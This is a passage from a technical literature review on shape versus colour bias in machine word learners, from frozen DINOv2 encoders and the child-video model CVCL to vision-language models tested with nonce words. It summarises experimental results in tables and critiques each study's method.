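If the examples separate the properties, retraining can take little compute. Kirichenko (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, retrained only the last linear layer of image classifiers, using a small set of images in which the background no longer predicted the class. This matched or beat more elaborate methods on standard benchmarks. In large networks trained on ImageNet, the same method reduced reliance on background and texture after minutes of training on one graphics processor.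 The layers below the last one therefore still encoded information that the original classifier underused.

No readout can recover a property that the encoder has discarded, which may be one reason the model trained on a child's head-camera video failed with colour words. A learner can also fail for lack of informative examples. If every cup in the training data is red and every bowl is blue, the examples don't show whether the words refer to shape or colour, even if the classifier has full access to shape. A child who hears "dax" once and extends it by shape already has an expectation about nouns that a new linear classifier lacks.

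### Nonce words on DINOv2

In *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) tested which words simple learners can acquire from a frozen self-supervised encoder, DINOv2-small, which turns each image into 384 numbers. The images came from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. The words were Lewis Carroll's inventions, such as "slithy", "mimsy" and "vorpal", which the learners received only as arbitrary identifiers without meaning.

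In the main test, a learner got five images for each of three words and then chose one of those words for each new image. The centroid learner was a prototype learner. An exemplar learner stored every example and compared new images with the stored ones. Logistic regression (a linear classifier) and several other learners used the same embeddings and examples.

In a first trial with frogs, horses and ships, the centroid learner named 59 of 60 new images correctly after five examples per word, and all 60 after ten. Vera anticipated the objection that the learner was only attaching new names to groups that DINOv2 had already formed. The main test therefore included words that each covered two classes, and the distance between those two classes in the embedding increased from word to word.

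| Each word covers | Centroid | Exemplar | Logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One class | 0.943 | 0.932 | 0.949 |
| Two nearby classes | 0.847 | 0.833 | 0.843 |
| Two moderately distant classes | 0.654 | 0.650 | 0.641 |
| Two distant classes | 0.530 | 0.529 | 0.535 |

Guessing would score 0.333. Accuracy fell with distance for every learner, and the learners differed from one another by no more than two points.

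An example with invented numbers shows why distance matters so much. Suppose that the average cat and the average dog have a similarity of 0.6, that the same is true of trucks and ships, and that all other pairs have a similarity of 0. If "slithy" covers cats and dogs and "mimsy" covers trucks and ships, a typical cat has a similarity of 0.89 to the slithy prototype and 0 to the mimsy one. If "slithy" covers cats and trucks and "mimsy" covers dogs and ships, the figures are 0.71 and 0.42. The typical cat still gets the right name, but real cats differ from the average, and many more of them will be closer to the wrong prototype than under the first grouping. Mistaking a cat for a dog leads to the wrong word only when different words cover cats and dogs.

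The centroid learner scored 0.530 on words for distant classes, well above chance (0.333), although Vera describes these words as approaching chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.510 to 0.550, so luck can't explain the difference. The learner could acquire these words, but much less well than words that covered one class: it gained about 30% of the possible improvement over guessing, compared with about 91%.

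The study also can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the encoder and how much from having few examples. Five images of a two-class word amount to two or three per class. That is well within the range where Sorscher and colleagues found no advantage for a classifier over a prototype, so logistic regression's score of only 0.535 is unsurprising. With fifty images per word, a classifier might learn the distant unions well. Vera concludes that the frozen embedding limits what a learner can acquire unless the representation adapts, but the experiment supports this only for learning from five examples.

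### Visual distance against relatedness in meaning

Classes that look alike are often related in meaning, so either kind of closeness could explain the results. Vera tried to separate them with CIFAR-100, which has 100 narrower classes and so 4,950 pairs. Vera measured visual distance as one minus the cosine similarity between the two classes' average DINOv2 embeddings. Distance in meaning was based on how far apart the two class names are in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific. The two distances were only weakly correlated (*r* = 0.155).

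Vera divided pairs of classes into four groups, according to whether each of two distances was above or below its median, and sampled 25 pairs from each group. One nonce word covered both classes in a pair and competed with two words that covered one class each. The table gives the average accuracy.

| | Close in WordNet | Distant in WordNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close in the embedding | 0.876 | 0.877 |
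| Distant in the embedding | 0.824 | 0.822 |

In a regression with both embedding distance and WordNet distance, only embedding distance mattered. Its partial *R*² was 0.245, so it explained about a quarter of the variation that WordNet distance left unexplained. The partial *R*² for WordNet distance was 0.002 (*p* = 0.660). Vera wrote the rules for interpreting the results before collecting the data, but not in an external registry, and reports one later correction to a diagnostic statistic that did not change these figures.

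The effect is smaller than in the first experiment, with a difference of about five points between close and distant pairs. This is partly because the two groups here come from splitting all pairs at the median, whereas the distant classes in the first experiment came from the far end of the range.

The null result for meaning is less informative than it looks, because these learners receive only embeddings and arbitrary labels. Relatedness in WordNet could help them only through some information in the embeddings that the distance between class averages failed to capture. Vera also presents the experiment as an answer to the objection that the first test was circular because it measured difficulty in the same embedding that the learners used. The second test rules out relatedness in meaning as the hidden cause, but it still takes its visual distance from DINOv2. An independent measure of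 visual similarity, such as people's judgements or another encoder's embeddings, would answer the objection better.

Neither experiment can show whether the distances follow shape or colour, because Vera varied the classes but not the cues. Horses and deer resemble each other in outline, coat and often surroundings, and any of these could bring their embeddings together. The images are also too small to contain much fine texture. The anagram pictures showed that DINOv2 can represent the arrangement of an object's parts, but not how much that arrangement affects these distances. A direct test would teach one word for cups of every colour and another for red things of every shape, and compare how many examples the learner needed for each.

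### Controls, retrieval and adapters

Vera also ran controls to check that the learning depended on the embeddings. Replacing each embedding with random numbers reduced naming accuracy to 0.300, about chance. When Vera gave each image another image's embedding by a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 0 because the rule exchanged the three words. One set of random labels gave a surprisingly high accuracy of 0.550, but the average over 100 such sets was 0.342.

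These controls show that the learners used information in DINOv2's embeddings rather than a quirk of the procedure. They don't show that DINOv2's training mattered, because random numbers contain no information about the image. An untrained DINOv2 or a simple record of each image's colours would have been a more demanding comparison, like the untrained network and raw pixels that Sorscher and colleagues used.

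Another check used images from outside the taught classes. The best similarity score separated familiar from unfamiliar images well (0.964, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). At the chosen threshold, the learner rejected every unfamiliar image, but also 30% of the familiar ones.

In the retrieval task, the reverse of naming, the learner was given a word and had to pick an image that fit it from a set of candidates. The hardest version had ten candidates, and the wrong ones were images whose DINOv2 embeddings were close to the target's.

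| Each word covers | Centroid | Exemplar | Logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One class | 0.465 | 0.497 | 0.616 |
| Two nearby classes | 0.306 | 0.380 | 0.448 |
| Two moderately distant classes | 0.274 | 0.341 | 0.387 |
| Two distant classes | 0.304 | 0.352 | 0.404 |

A learner that stored the examples did better than a centroid learner, which averaged them. The gain was largest, about seven points, for words covering two nearby classes. Vera attributes this to memory, since an average loses the individual examples. With the same five examples per word, logistic regression did better still, scoring 10 to 15 points above the centroid learner. The embeddings therefore contained information about the words that similarity to an average did not use. Naming got steadily worse with distance, but retrieval did not.

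In the last experiments, several learners started from different examples and compared their answers. Even without feedback, all of them agreed on 93% of images, presumably because they shared an encoder, and feedback raised this to 98%. Vera then gave each learner an adapter, a small adjustable layer on top of the frozen embeddings, but agreeing on words did not bring the learners' internal versions of a word closer together. After feedback based on agreement, the average distance between learners was 0.058, no better than with the adapter frozen and worse than the 0.039 after random feedback. Groups of learners that communicated separately did not drift apart either.

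The adapters adjusted to feedback about agreement, using easy words that each covered one class and on which accuracy was already close to its ceiling, so the result doesn't show that adapters can't help a learner acquire difficult words. Vera did not test whether training an adapter makes words for distant classes learnable, and names that as a next step.

### Learners that already know a language

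The learners in Vera's study start with no knowledge of words. A vision-language model starts with a language model that has learned from text how words relate to one another, which can extend what it learns from images. Sorscher and colleagues demonstrated this simply by using a rotation, a shift and a change of scale to align word vectors, derived from patterns of word use in text, with a ResNet-50's embeddings of familiar categories. They then turned the names of unfamiliar categories into prototypes without any pictures. These prototypes picked the right one of two categories 93.4% of the time, slightly more often than prototypes from a single photograph. However, the ResNet-50 had learned from labels, which may have made its embeddings easier to match to words.

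In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) froze an image encoder and GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and trained only a linear layer between them to produce captions. They compared three encoders: the masked-image model BEIT, a CNN trained on labels, and CLIP. All three conveyed visual properties, such as an animal's size, equally well. BEIT was worse at conveying the exact category, so the language model might confuse a hippo with an elephant. The comparison isn't fully controlled, since the language model received 196 vectors per image from BEIT, 144 from CLIP and only 2 from the CNN.

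In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model connected to a frozen image encoder can apply a word to images when none of its training images came with that word. They connected a frozen DINOv2-large or SigLIP to a frozen Qwen3 or Llama 3.2 by training a small two-layer network between them. Their images showed objects from 1,216 specific categories, such as koala and parrot, which fell under 53 broader ones, such as animal and bird. In the strictest version, they trained the network only on yes-or-no questions about the specific categories, such as "Is there a koala in this image?" They then tested the system on new images with questions about the broader categories, such as whether the image showed an animal.

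The systems did much better than chance. With the largest language model, Qwen3-8B, they reached a macro F1 of 78.4. Macro F1 averages performance on the "yes" and "no" questions, so always giving the more common answer would score only 39.2. With randomly initialised language models, the systems learned the specific categories but were close to chance on the broader ones, so the knowledge that a koala is an animal came from the language model's training on text. DINOv2 and SigLIP gave statistically indistinguishable results, so DINOv2 was good enough for this task despite being trained without any text. This contrasts with BEIT's weakness on exact categories, but the two are different encoders, and answering a yes-or-no question is easier than writing a caption.

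If the language model were only applying the rule that koalas are animals, it should not matter which pictures went with the word "koala". Xu and colleagues tested this by shuffling the specific names before training. They shuffled names within a broader category in one version, so that "crow" might go with pictures of penguins, and across categories in the other, so that "crow" might go with kayaks. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on the broader words.

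| Names in training | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Correct | 78.4 |
| Shuffled within a broader category | 79.8 |
| Shuffled across broader categories | 50.0 |

Calling penguins crows did not lower the score, because the pictures paired with bird names still all showed birds. Pairing bird names with pictures of kayaks and hummus reduced the score to about chance. So the trained layers evidently did not translate each picture into its assigned word for the language model to reason from. A word could be extended to new cases only if the pictures paired with it resembled one another.

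Xu and colleagues measured how much images in the same broader category resemble each other, which they call visual coherence, as the average cosine similarity between their DINOv2 embeddings. It was 0.27 with the correct names and 0.12 after the shuffle across categories. Among the 53 broader words, those with more coherent images scored higher, but the language model's knowledge of the category in text made no detectable difference.

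In a smaller experiment, they swapped whole categories, so that all the bird names went with pictures of school supplies and vice versa. Each set of pictures still belonged together but had the wrong names. The system learned the specific names as well as before (95.2 against 93.8). On the broader words it scored 51.5, compared with 57.5 without the swap and 34.7 by chance. That difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.19), but the experiment had only ten categories, so it can't rule out a real drop of about that size. The results do suggest that a trained layer can attach almost any name to images that the encoder groups together.

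This evidence has the same gap as Vera's. Coherence is based on DINOv2's own distances, so a broader word could be easy to extend because its members share a shape, a texture, a colour or a typical background. Vera's learners receive one summary of the image, while Xu and colleagues' learners receive a separate embedding for every patch, which may preserve more about how the parts are arranged.

Some words may be out of reach for such a system even with direct teaching. Xu and colleagues tried to test whether a system trained on questions about "below" could work out "above", but it never learned "below" well enough for the test to be informative. They cite other evidence that vision-language models are unreliable on spatial relations, but their experiment does not show whether the failure lies in the encoder, the small trained network or the language model.

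## Do language learners extend new words by shape?

Some language learners extend new words by shape, and others by colour. The outcome seems to depend on which words the learner already knows and how its vision part was trained. Some of the tested systems train the vision part together with the words, while others use a frozen pretrained encoder. Large vision-language models receive the new word only in a prompt, so none of their weights change. No study seems to have given the dax test to a word learner built on a frozen self-supervised encoder, so the evidence for that case is indirect.

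### Learning to see and to name together

In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) trained a software agent in a simulated 3D room. In each episode the agent received one word, such as "pencil" or "blue", and saw two rotating objects. It earned 10 points for bumping into the object that fitted the word and lost 10 for bumping into the other. The convolutional network it used for vision started from random weights and learned from these rewards along with the rest of the system, so nothing was pretrained or frozen.

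The researchers also taught the agent ambiguous words. "Dax" always went with a black pencil, and the agent encountered no other black things or pencils. In the test, it heard "dax" and had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. Blue things and forks were new to it. The researchers scored each shape choice +10 and each colour choice −10, then averaged the scores over 1,000 test episodes. An average of +6 would mean the agent chose by shape 80% of the time.

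The only thing that differed between the three versions of the training was the set of ordinary words.

| Shape words taught | Colour words taught | How the agent extended "dax" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | Strongly by colour |
| 8 | 8 | By colour |
| 20 | 0 | By shape |

Hill and colleagues suggest that the agent favoured colour under the equal mix because it receives colour directly, as the red, green and blue values of each pixel, but has to work out shape. This fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that colour becomes easier to decode than shape when both predict a label equally well, as colour and shape did for "dax".

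They also suggest that the shape preference Ritter and colleagues found in an ImageNet-trained network may have come from ImageNet's labels rather than the network's convolutional design, because ImageNet has many more categories based on shape than on colour. Their own network was also convolutional, and it preferred shape or colour depending on its vocabulary.

This is good evidence that words can set the preference, since the agent and its world stayed the same. It is less clear how many shape words a learner needs, because the 20/0 version has both more shape words than the 8/8 version and no colour words, and the experiment doesn't separate the two differences. None of the three versions resembles a child's vocabulary, which is mostly nouns with some colour words. The agent also learned "dax" over many episodes, whereas the child in the original experiment heard it once. The published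 curves average the best five of 16 training runs.

The experiment also does not show where in the agent the preference arose. Training on the vocabulary could have changed the vision part, the layers above it, or both, so the result may not carry over to a learner built on a frozen encoder.

*Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) comes to a similar conclusion with a simpler system. A small convolutional network learned to name objects and developed a shape bias from relatively few categories and examples. The paper tracked the bias and the network's vocabulary through training, because in toddlers the appearance of a shape bias predicts when vocabulary growth speeds up. In the network, too, the two depended considerably on each other, and learning began to flatten after about 30 passes through the training data. However, as in Hill and colleagues' 20/0 version, every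 name in the training referred only to shape.

*The Emergence of the Shape Bias Results from Communicative Efficiency* (2021) offers an explanation for why vocabularies favour shape. It argues that pressure to communicate efficiently can produce and sustain the bias, beyond what people's other learning strategies contribute. On that account, some of the preference comes from how speakers use language rather than how a learner sees.

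### Children and a network on the same categories

In Qiu and Leong (2026), *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, 24 children aged five to seven and a ResNet-18 learned the same made-up categories, such as "modi". Each category was defined by shape, size or surface pattern. A child saw six pairs of pictures for six seconds each. The experimenter gave the name for one, three or all six of the pairs ("Look! These are both modis" or "Only this is a modi") and said only "Look at these!" for the others. The child then picked out the modis from 12 new pictures.

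The researchers also varied how easy the pairs were to compare. In aligned pairs, the defining feature stood out, as when two modis shared a pattern but differed in colour. In poorly aligned pairs, the two modis also shared a colour, or a modi and a non-modi differed in several ways.

The network trained on this task for 200 passes, with 20 random starts, and learned its vision part and the categories together. The paper leaves pretrained encoders to future work. The table gives the percentage correct, and guessing would give 50%.

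| Defining feature | Pairs | Children, 1 label | Network, 1 label | Children, 6 labels | Network, 6 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | Aligned | 100 | 53 | 96 | 80 |
| Shape | Poorly aligned | 79 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Size | Aligned | 69 | 91 | 100 | 90 |
| Size | Poorly aligned | 56 | 100 | 48 | 100 |
| Pattern | Aligned | 100 | 68 | 100 | 90 |
| Pattern | Poorly aligned | 81 | 72 | 82 | 93 |

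Shape was among the easiest features for the children to learn and the hardest for the network. Averaged over the other conditions, children were 22 points more accurate on shape than on size. They learned size and pattern less well when the pairs were poorly aligned, but alignment did not significantly affect shape (*p* = 0.092). Extra labels did not reliably help the children. The network learned shape only when it had extra labels and the pairs were aligned.

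Two differences make it harder to compare the network's scores with the children's. First, for the unlabelled pairs, the network received a signal indicating whether the two pictures belonged to the same category, while the children heard only "Look at these!" Second, as the paper describes it, a child's score is the share of the six category members that the child identified, so a child who picked all 12 pictures would score 100%. The network's score also depends on whether it rejected the pictures outside the category. Each figure for the children comes from about eight children, so small differences between cells mean little.

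The study measures how well a learner picks up each feature when that feature defines the category, so it is closer to a test of sensitivity than of preference. It also compares children who have spent years seeing and naming things with a network that has done neither, so the contrast could come from experience as easily as from any deeper difference between children and networks.

### One child's words on a frozen encoder

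*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CVCL, the model that was at chance on colour words in Batsell and colleagues' tests. The researchers used 61 hours of video from a camera worn on one child's head, covering about 1% of the child's waking life between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They extracted 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances by the people around the child.

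CVCL has an image encoder and a language encoder. The language encoder represents each word as a vector and averages the vectors for the words in an utterance. The model learns to match each frame with the utterance that went with it, using contrastive training like CLIP's but with far less data.

Words could have done little to shape the image encoder in the 2024 paper, even though the paper uses the term joint representation learning. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, explain that the encoder, a ResNeXt network, was trained beforehand on the child's video alone and stayed frozen while the model learned words. Only a linear projection on top of it could change, so the speech could have altered the weight of each cue but could not have restored one that the encoder had discarded.

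Vong and colleagues tested each word by comparing it with four images, only one of which matched the word, so chance was 25%. They took the image with the highest cosine similarity as the answer. One test used frames from the child's own video and covered 22 categories, such as "ball", "crib" and "sand". The other used photographs of objects from 64 categories on white backgrounds, much like the pictures in laboratory studies of infants.

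| Model | Child's own video | Objects on white |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVCL | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| CVCL trained with utterances shuffled among frames | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| CVCL on a random frozen encoder | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Linear probe on the pretrained encoder | 81.6% | 90.7% |

The two controls show that CVCL needed both words paired with frames and a trained encoder. CLIP is a weak upper bound on the first test because some categories, such as "floor" and "hand", are ambiguous in frames from a home video. A CVCL variant labelled "scratch", which presumably trained its encoder together with the words, scored 58.3%, so pretraining the encoder may have helped only a little.

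CVCL did much worse on white backgrounds, although it beat chance on 58 of the 64 categories and exceeded 50% on 16 of them. Most of this shortfall probably does not come from the encoder, because a linear probe on the same frozen encoder reached 90.7% after training on pictures of this type. The embeddings do separate the categories, but CVCL lacked a good link from its words to those parts of the embedding. Some words were rare, with three examples each for "desk", "kayak" and "pizza" against 481 for "ball".

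Other errors came from the speech. The child mostly heard "hand" while playing in sand, so the model linked the word with sand. Accuracy was also lower for words whose images were more spread out in the embedding (*r* = −0.48), much as Vera found for nonce words on DINOv2.

None of this shows that CVCL extends words by shape. A photograph of a butterfly on white matches earlier butterflies in outline, parts, colour and texture, and the three wrong pictures usually differ in all of them. The white background rules out only that the model relied on the surroundings. Vong and colleagues did not test for a shape bias, but they list it among several factors that might improve word learning if it does not already emerge from training. Earlier tests of encoders trained on the same child's video found a weak colour signal and mostly shape choices on silhouettes, but these are only indirect evidence.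 Nobody seems to have taught CVCL a new word and then tested whether it extends the word to a shape match or to a colour or texture match.

### The same approach with three children

A model trained on one child's recordings might depend on the quirks of that household, so Vong and Lake used about 500 hours of recordings from all three children in the collection. They automatically transcribed these into 266,000 utterances. They also replaced the ResNeXt with a vision transformer, trained with DINO separately on each child's video. As before, they froze the encoder apart from a linear projection.

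On the original 22 categories, the new version scored 56.9% with automatic transcripts of the same videos, against 61.6% for the 2024 model. The transcripts may account for the drop, but the image encoder and part of the language encoder had also changed. When the training videos did not overlap with the test videos, the score was 57.1%, so the model did not rely on having seen the test scenes. The score rose only to 63.2% with about 3.5 times as much training data as the original model had. Replacing the averaged word lists with a small transformer, which can take word order into account, brought no consistent gain.

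To compare the children, Vong and Lake tested the models on 41 categories, using frames from each child's own recordings. The models trained on two of the children, S and Y, reached 51% and 49%, and the best model for the third, A, reached 43%. After watching some of A's videos, Vong and Lake suspect that the speech explains the lower score, because A's parents often talked to each other about things the camera did not show. But each encoder had also learned from a different child's video, so the study can't show whether the speech or the vision made the difference.

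The result makes it more credible that such a model can learn names from a child's everyday experience. It doesn't show whether the model extends words by shape, because every test image came from the household where the model had learned the word, and probably often showed the same cup or shoe.

### Concepts that nobody named

If CVCL's encoder represents more than the model's words can identify, another method should be able to find it. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues, 2025) examined the encoder's individual units, each of which responds more strongly to some images than to others.

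1. They ran a large set of pictures through CVCL's encoder and recorded how strongly each unit responded.
2. They used CLIP to measure how well each of about 30,000 words fitted each picture.
3. They labelled each unit with the word whose fit best followed the unit's responses. A unit that responded mainly to rugs received the label "rug".
4. To test "rug", they took the best unit with that label, showed the encoder four pictures and chose the one to which the unit responded most.

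This method was right 79.5% of the time for objects whose names occurred in the parents' speech, compared with 36.2% when CVCL matched words to pictures in its usual way. It was right 76.8% of the time for objects whose names never occurred in the parents' speech.

These figures somewhat overstate the encoder's ability. The names came from CLIP, which had already learned them. The pictures used to label the units included the test pictures, so the method could pick units that happened to suit them. The method also applied only to objects for which some unit had received the right label, slightly less than half of the 200 kinds. Even a randomly initialised network yielded labels for about 28%, so some labels must be accidental.

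An encoder trained with DINO on the same video, without any speech, did equally well, at 77.5% and 78.0%. Ke and colleagues take this to suggest that different self-supervised methods arrive at similar representations when they learn from the same images. A simpler explanation is that CVCL's encoder stayed frozen after its own training on that video, so the speech could hardly have changed it. This would also explain why the parents' speech did not improve results on colour in Batsell and colleagues' tests.

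So what CVCL can recognise depends mainly on the video, and what it can name depends on the speech and the projection. The method doesn't show which properties the units respond to. A unit that picks out rugs could be responding to a flat outline, a woven texture or a typical position on the floor.

### New words in a prompt

Vision-language models can pick up a new word from a prompt that shows a picture with a name and then asks about another picture. The encoder and the language model don't change, so any learning is in how the model uses the prompt.

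When three such models had to generalise a new category from a few examples that left its boundary unclear, they generally favoured shape over colour. This preference tended to be stronger when the examples were pictures than when they were written descriptions. The image encoder doesn't process written descriptions, so any shape preference with text must come from the language model. The extra preference with pictures could come from the encoder or from how the language model learned to use its output.

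Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, compared models with people on objects that changed step by step. They used image generators to make 90 objects: 30 familiar ones such as a chair, 30 combinations such as a boar crossed with a toaster, and 30 that resemble nothing real. They gave each object a made-up name, such as "blomwich" for the chair. They then altered each picture in 11 ways, in up to 20 increasing steps, producing 19,176 images in total. Some changes affected only the surface, such as noise, colour, texture or background. Others bent the object's shape, added parts or removed them.

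The main test showed the original with its name, then an altered version, and asked whether both could be called by that name, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The models tested were Qwen2-VL, Idefics3, Molmo2, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all weaker than the best models of late 2026. For the human baseline, 30 adults rated 800 pairs, with three ratings per pair.

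People and models lowered their ratings most for added and removed parts, then for bent shapes and a rougher drawing style. Changes of colour, size or background had little effect on most models, though Molmo2 gave ratings below 5 when colour changed. Of the five models, Idefics3 had the lowest rank correlation with people's ratings across kinds of change (0.69 to 0.77) and GPT-4o Mini had the highest (0.90 to 0.93).

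People and models agreed closely on how far to extend a name when texture or colour changed, but not when parts were removed or the shape was bent. By the tenth step of those changes, people's average rating had fallen below 3, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. By the last step, people rated new objects two points lower than familiar ones, whereas the models' ratings barely depended on familiarity. Tür and colleagues relate this to the idea that people think a familiar kind has an underlying nature that survives changes to its appearance, so an altered chair is still a chair. The models seem to rely mainly on how similar the pictures look.

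Some of the models' high ratings may have nothing to do with vision. Tür and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL 1,000 pairs of entirely different objects and asked the same question. A person would answer 1 or 2. The model's most common answer was 3, and in 30% of cases it answered 6, mostly when the second object was entirely new. A tendency to agree with the question would produce this pattern even if the encoder distinguished the objects correctly. The researchers ran this check on only one of the five models.

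Twenty steps of removing parts may alter a picture far more than twenty steps of blending in a new texture, so a steeper fall in ratings for shape changes doesn't by itself prove that shape counts for more. Also, 18% of the altered pictures were faulty in a manual check of 100. Neither problem much affects the gap between people and models, since both rated the same pictures. But the test never sets a shape match against a texture match, so it is stronger evidence of sensitivity to shape and parts than of a preference for them over texture.

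In another test, models had to name the altered picture after seeing the original, labelled with its made-up name, among four distractors. They used the made-up name least for familiar objects and most for wholly new ones. GPT-4o Mini was especially likely to use the ordinary word instead. Young children similarly resist a second name for a thing they can already name. This result most likely reflects the language side of the models, because they must choose between two words for a picture they evidently recognise.

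### Can words alone teach the preference?

A text-only model has no image encoder, so anything it learned about shape would have to come from patterns in the words. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, tested whether small language models can learn the general rule that things with the same name share a shape. Psychologists call such a rule about categories an overhypothesis. Unlike the fact that balls are round, it also applies to categories the learner has just met.

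The training text consisted of made-up sentences about 32 nouns, such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing." In the main version, the word in the shape position ("mundi") was the same for every blicket, while the colour and texture words varied. Cacioli trained transformers with 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters on eight versions of the text, for a total of 120 runs.

Every model learned the pairs in its training text. Given a trained noun and two shape words, it assigned the correct word a higher probability 100% of the time. For new nouns, accuracy in the main version was 51 to 52%, about chance, and neither larger models nor more text helped. Cacioli concludes that learning to predict the next word is not enough to form the rule, at least at this scale. To check that the text contained the regularity, Cacioli fitted a statistical model that can learn rules of this kind, and it found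 the regularity.

That check shows that the rule was there to learn, but not that the test could detect whether the model had learned it. In the main test, as Cacioli describes it, the model receives a new noun and must choose which of two shape words goes with it. Someone who knew that the members of every kind share a shape still could not tell whether a "wug" is mundi or some other shape, and would also score 50%. The rule becomes useful only after the learner has seen one wug, because the learner can then expect the next one to have the same shape.

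A more informative result comes from a version of the text in which some nouns went with a fixed shape, others went with a fixed texture, and different sentence patterns marked the two groups. The models chose the right texture word 98 to 100% of the time when the sentence pattern was present, but only 14 to 24% of the time, well below chance, when they had the noun alone. They had evidently tied the choice to the sentence pattern and not to the noun, or had fallen back on shape words as a default. Children also use sentence patterns (for example, "some dax" makes them attend to material), but they can then apply what they have learned to an object in front of them.

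## Can the preference be changed, and at which stage?

The preference is easiest to change while the encoder is still learning. Altering the training images raised one network's shape bias from 0.34 to 0.90, whereas rewording the prompt given to a trained vision-language model raised its shape bias by only a few points. A word learner built on a frozen encoder can't change the embeddings, but it could learn to weight their parts differently.

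### Training on a simulated childhood

Newborns see a blurred, faint and nearly colourless world. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, turned measurements of how sight matures between birth and age 25 into a schedule for altering training images. The schedule, which they call a developmental visual diet (DVD), varies three aspects of vision:

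- Acuity is the ability to see fine detail. The schedule blurs each image, and the blur shrinks as the simulated child grows. For an image 224 pixels wide, 20/600 vision corresponds to a blur with a standard deviation of about 9 pixels, and normal 20/20 vision to about 0.3 pixels.
- Contrast sensitivity is the ability to see faint differences between light and dark. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, some coarse and some fine, some strong and some weak. The schedule deletes the patterns that are too weak to see at the simulated age.
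- Colour sensitivity grows from none to an adult's. The schedule mixes each image with a grey copy of itself and gradually reduces the share of grey.

The rule for contrast is

threshold = *P* × β × (1 − *C*) / max(*t*/λ, 1)

where *P* is the strength of the strongest pattern in the image and *C* is the contrast sensitivity at age *t* in months, from 0 to 1. The settings β and λ control how severe the threshold is at birth and how fast it eases. In the balanced version β is 0.0001, so a simulated newborn with *C* = 0 loses every pattern weaker than one ten-thousandth of the strongest. That removes a good deal, because the fine patterns in photographs are far weaker than the coarse ones. When *C* reaches 1, nothing disappears.

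Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ecoset, a set of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, and tested them on sharp images. The network with ordinary training finished with a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. Its shape bias averaged about 0.43 during training, and it preferred texture throughout. DVD-P, a version of the diet tuned for accuracy, reached a shape bias of 0.70 and an accuracy of 65.0%. The balanced version, DVD-B, reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. DVD-S, tuned for shape, reached 0.90, slightly above the 0.88 measured in children aged four to six.

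To find out which aspect mattered, they let only some of the three mature and kept the others at adult level from the start.

| Aspects of vision that matured | Shape bias |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.34 |
| Acuity | 0.41 |
| Acuity and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast sensitivity | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Contrast sensitivity alone produced about three quarters of the gain, though each figure comes from a single training run. Lu and colleagues explain that strong coarse patterns carry an object's overall structure, while weak coarse patterns carry mostly texture. Blur leaves both kinds in place, but the contrast threshold removes the weak ones. The small effect of acuity agrees with the earlier augmentation experiments, in which blur raised shape bias by only a few points.

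To test whether the diet was just another set of augmentations, Lu and colleagues applied the same values of blur, contrast and colour in random order. From about 20 simulated months onwards, the network trained in the natural order kept a higher shape bias than the shuffled one, across three runs. They plot this comparison without giving exact figures, so it shows that order matters but not how much of the gain remains after shuffling.

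A higher score might also mean only that the diet had weakened the use of texture. IllusionBench helps to distinguish this from better use of shape. It contains 6,874 scenes whose elements together form one of 16 shapes, such as a teapot hidden in a forest. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of the images. A ResNet-50 trained on restyled photographs, which raise shape bias but not the configural score, named it in 14.3%. DVD-S named the shape in 36.2% and the scene in 20.1%, against about 60% for the scene in other models. The diet therefore improved the use of shape as well as weakening the use of texture. But DVD-P, the version that lost no accuracy on ecoset, named the shape in only 16.4%, so most of the improvement came from stronger settings.

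All these networks learned from labels. Lu and colleagues also applied the balanced diet to two self-supervised methods, SimCLR and BYOL, on three image collections, and shape bias rose in the same way. They again show this in a chart, with one run per encoder, and don't report how much accuracy these encoders lost. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that changing the training images, without changing the objective, can make a self-supervised encoder rely more on shape.

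These encoders learned without names, so they also bear on the dispute about children's shape bias. Poor early eyesight might lead children to favour shape before words do. Lu and colleagues point out that their main network became shape-biased at a simulated age of about 20 months, close to the age when children do. That match is weak evidence, because they chose how many months each pass through the data represented.

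Cai and Lin (2026), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, tried a similar schedule on self-supervised encoders that learned from videos of objects. The videos went from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp, with frames in natural order. Encoders that began this way and then switched to standard training recognised objects and judged depth better than encoders given only standard training. They also tested the encoders on cue-conflict images and silhouettes, but better recognition and depth perception don't by themselves imply a stronger preference for shape.

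### Learning outlines before contrastive training

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning*, left texture in the images and changed the training so that the contrastive encoder would also represent outlines.

1. A separate network cuts the main object out of each training photograph and leaves a plain silhouette.
2. The encoder turns the silhouettes into embeddings, and a clustering algorithm groups similar ones. The average of each group is a shape prototype.
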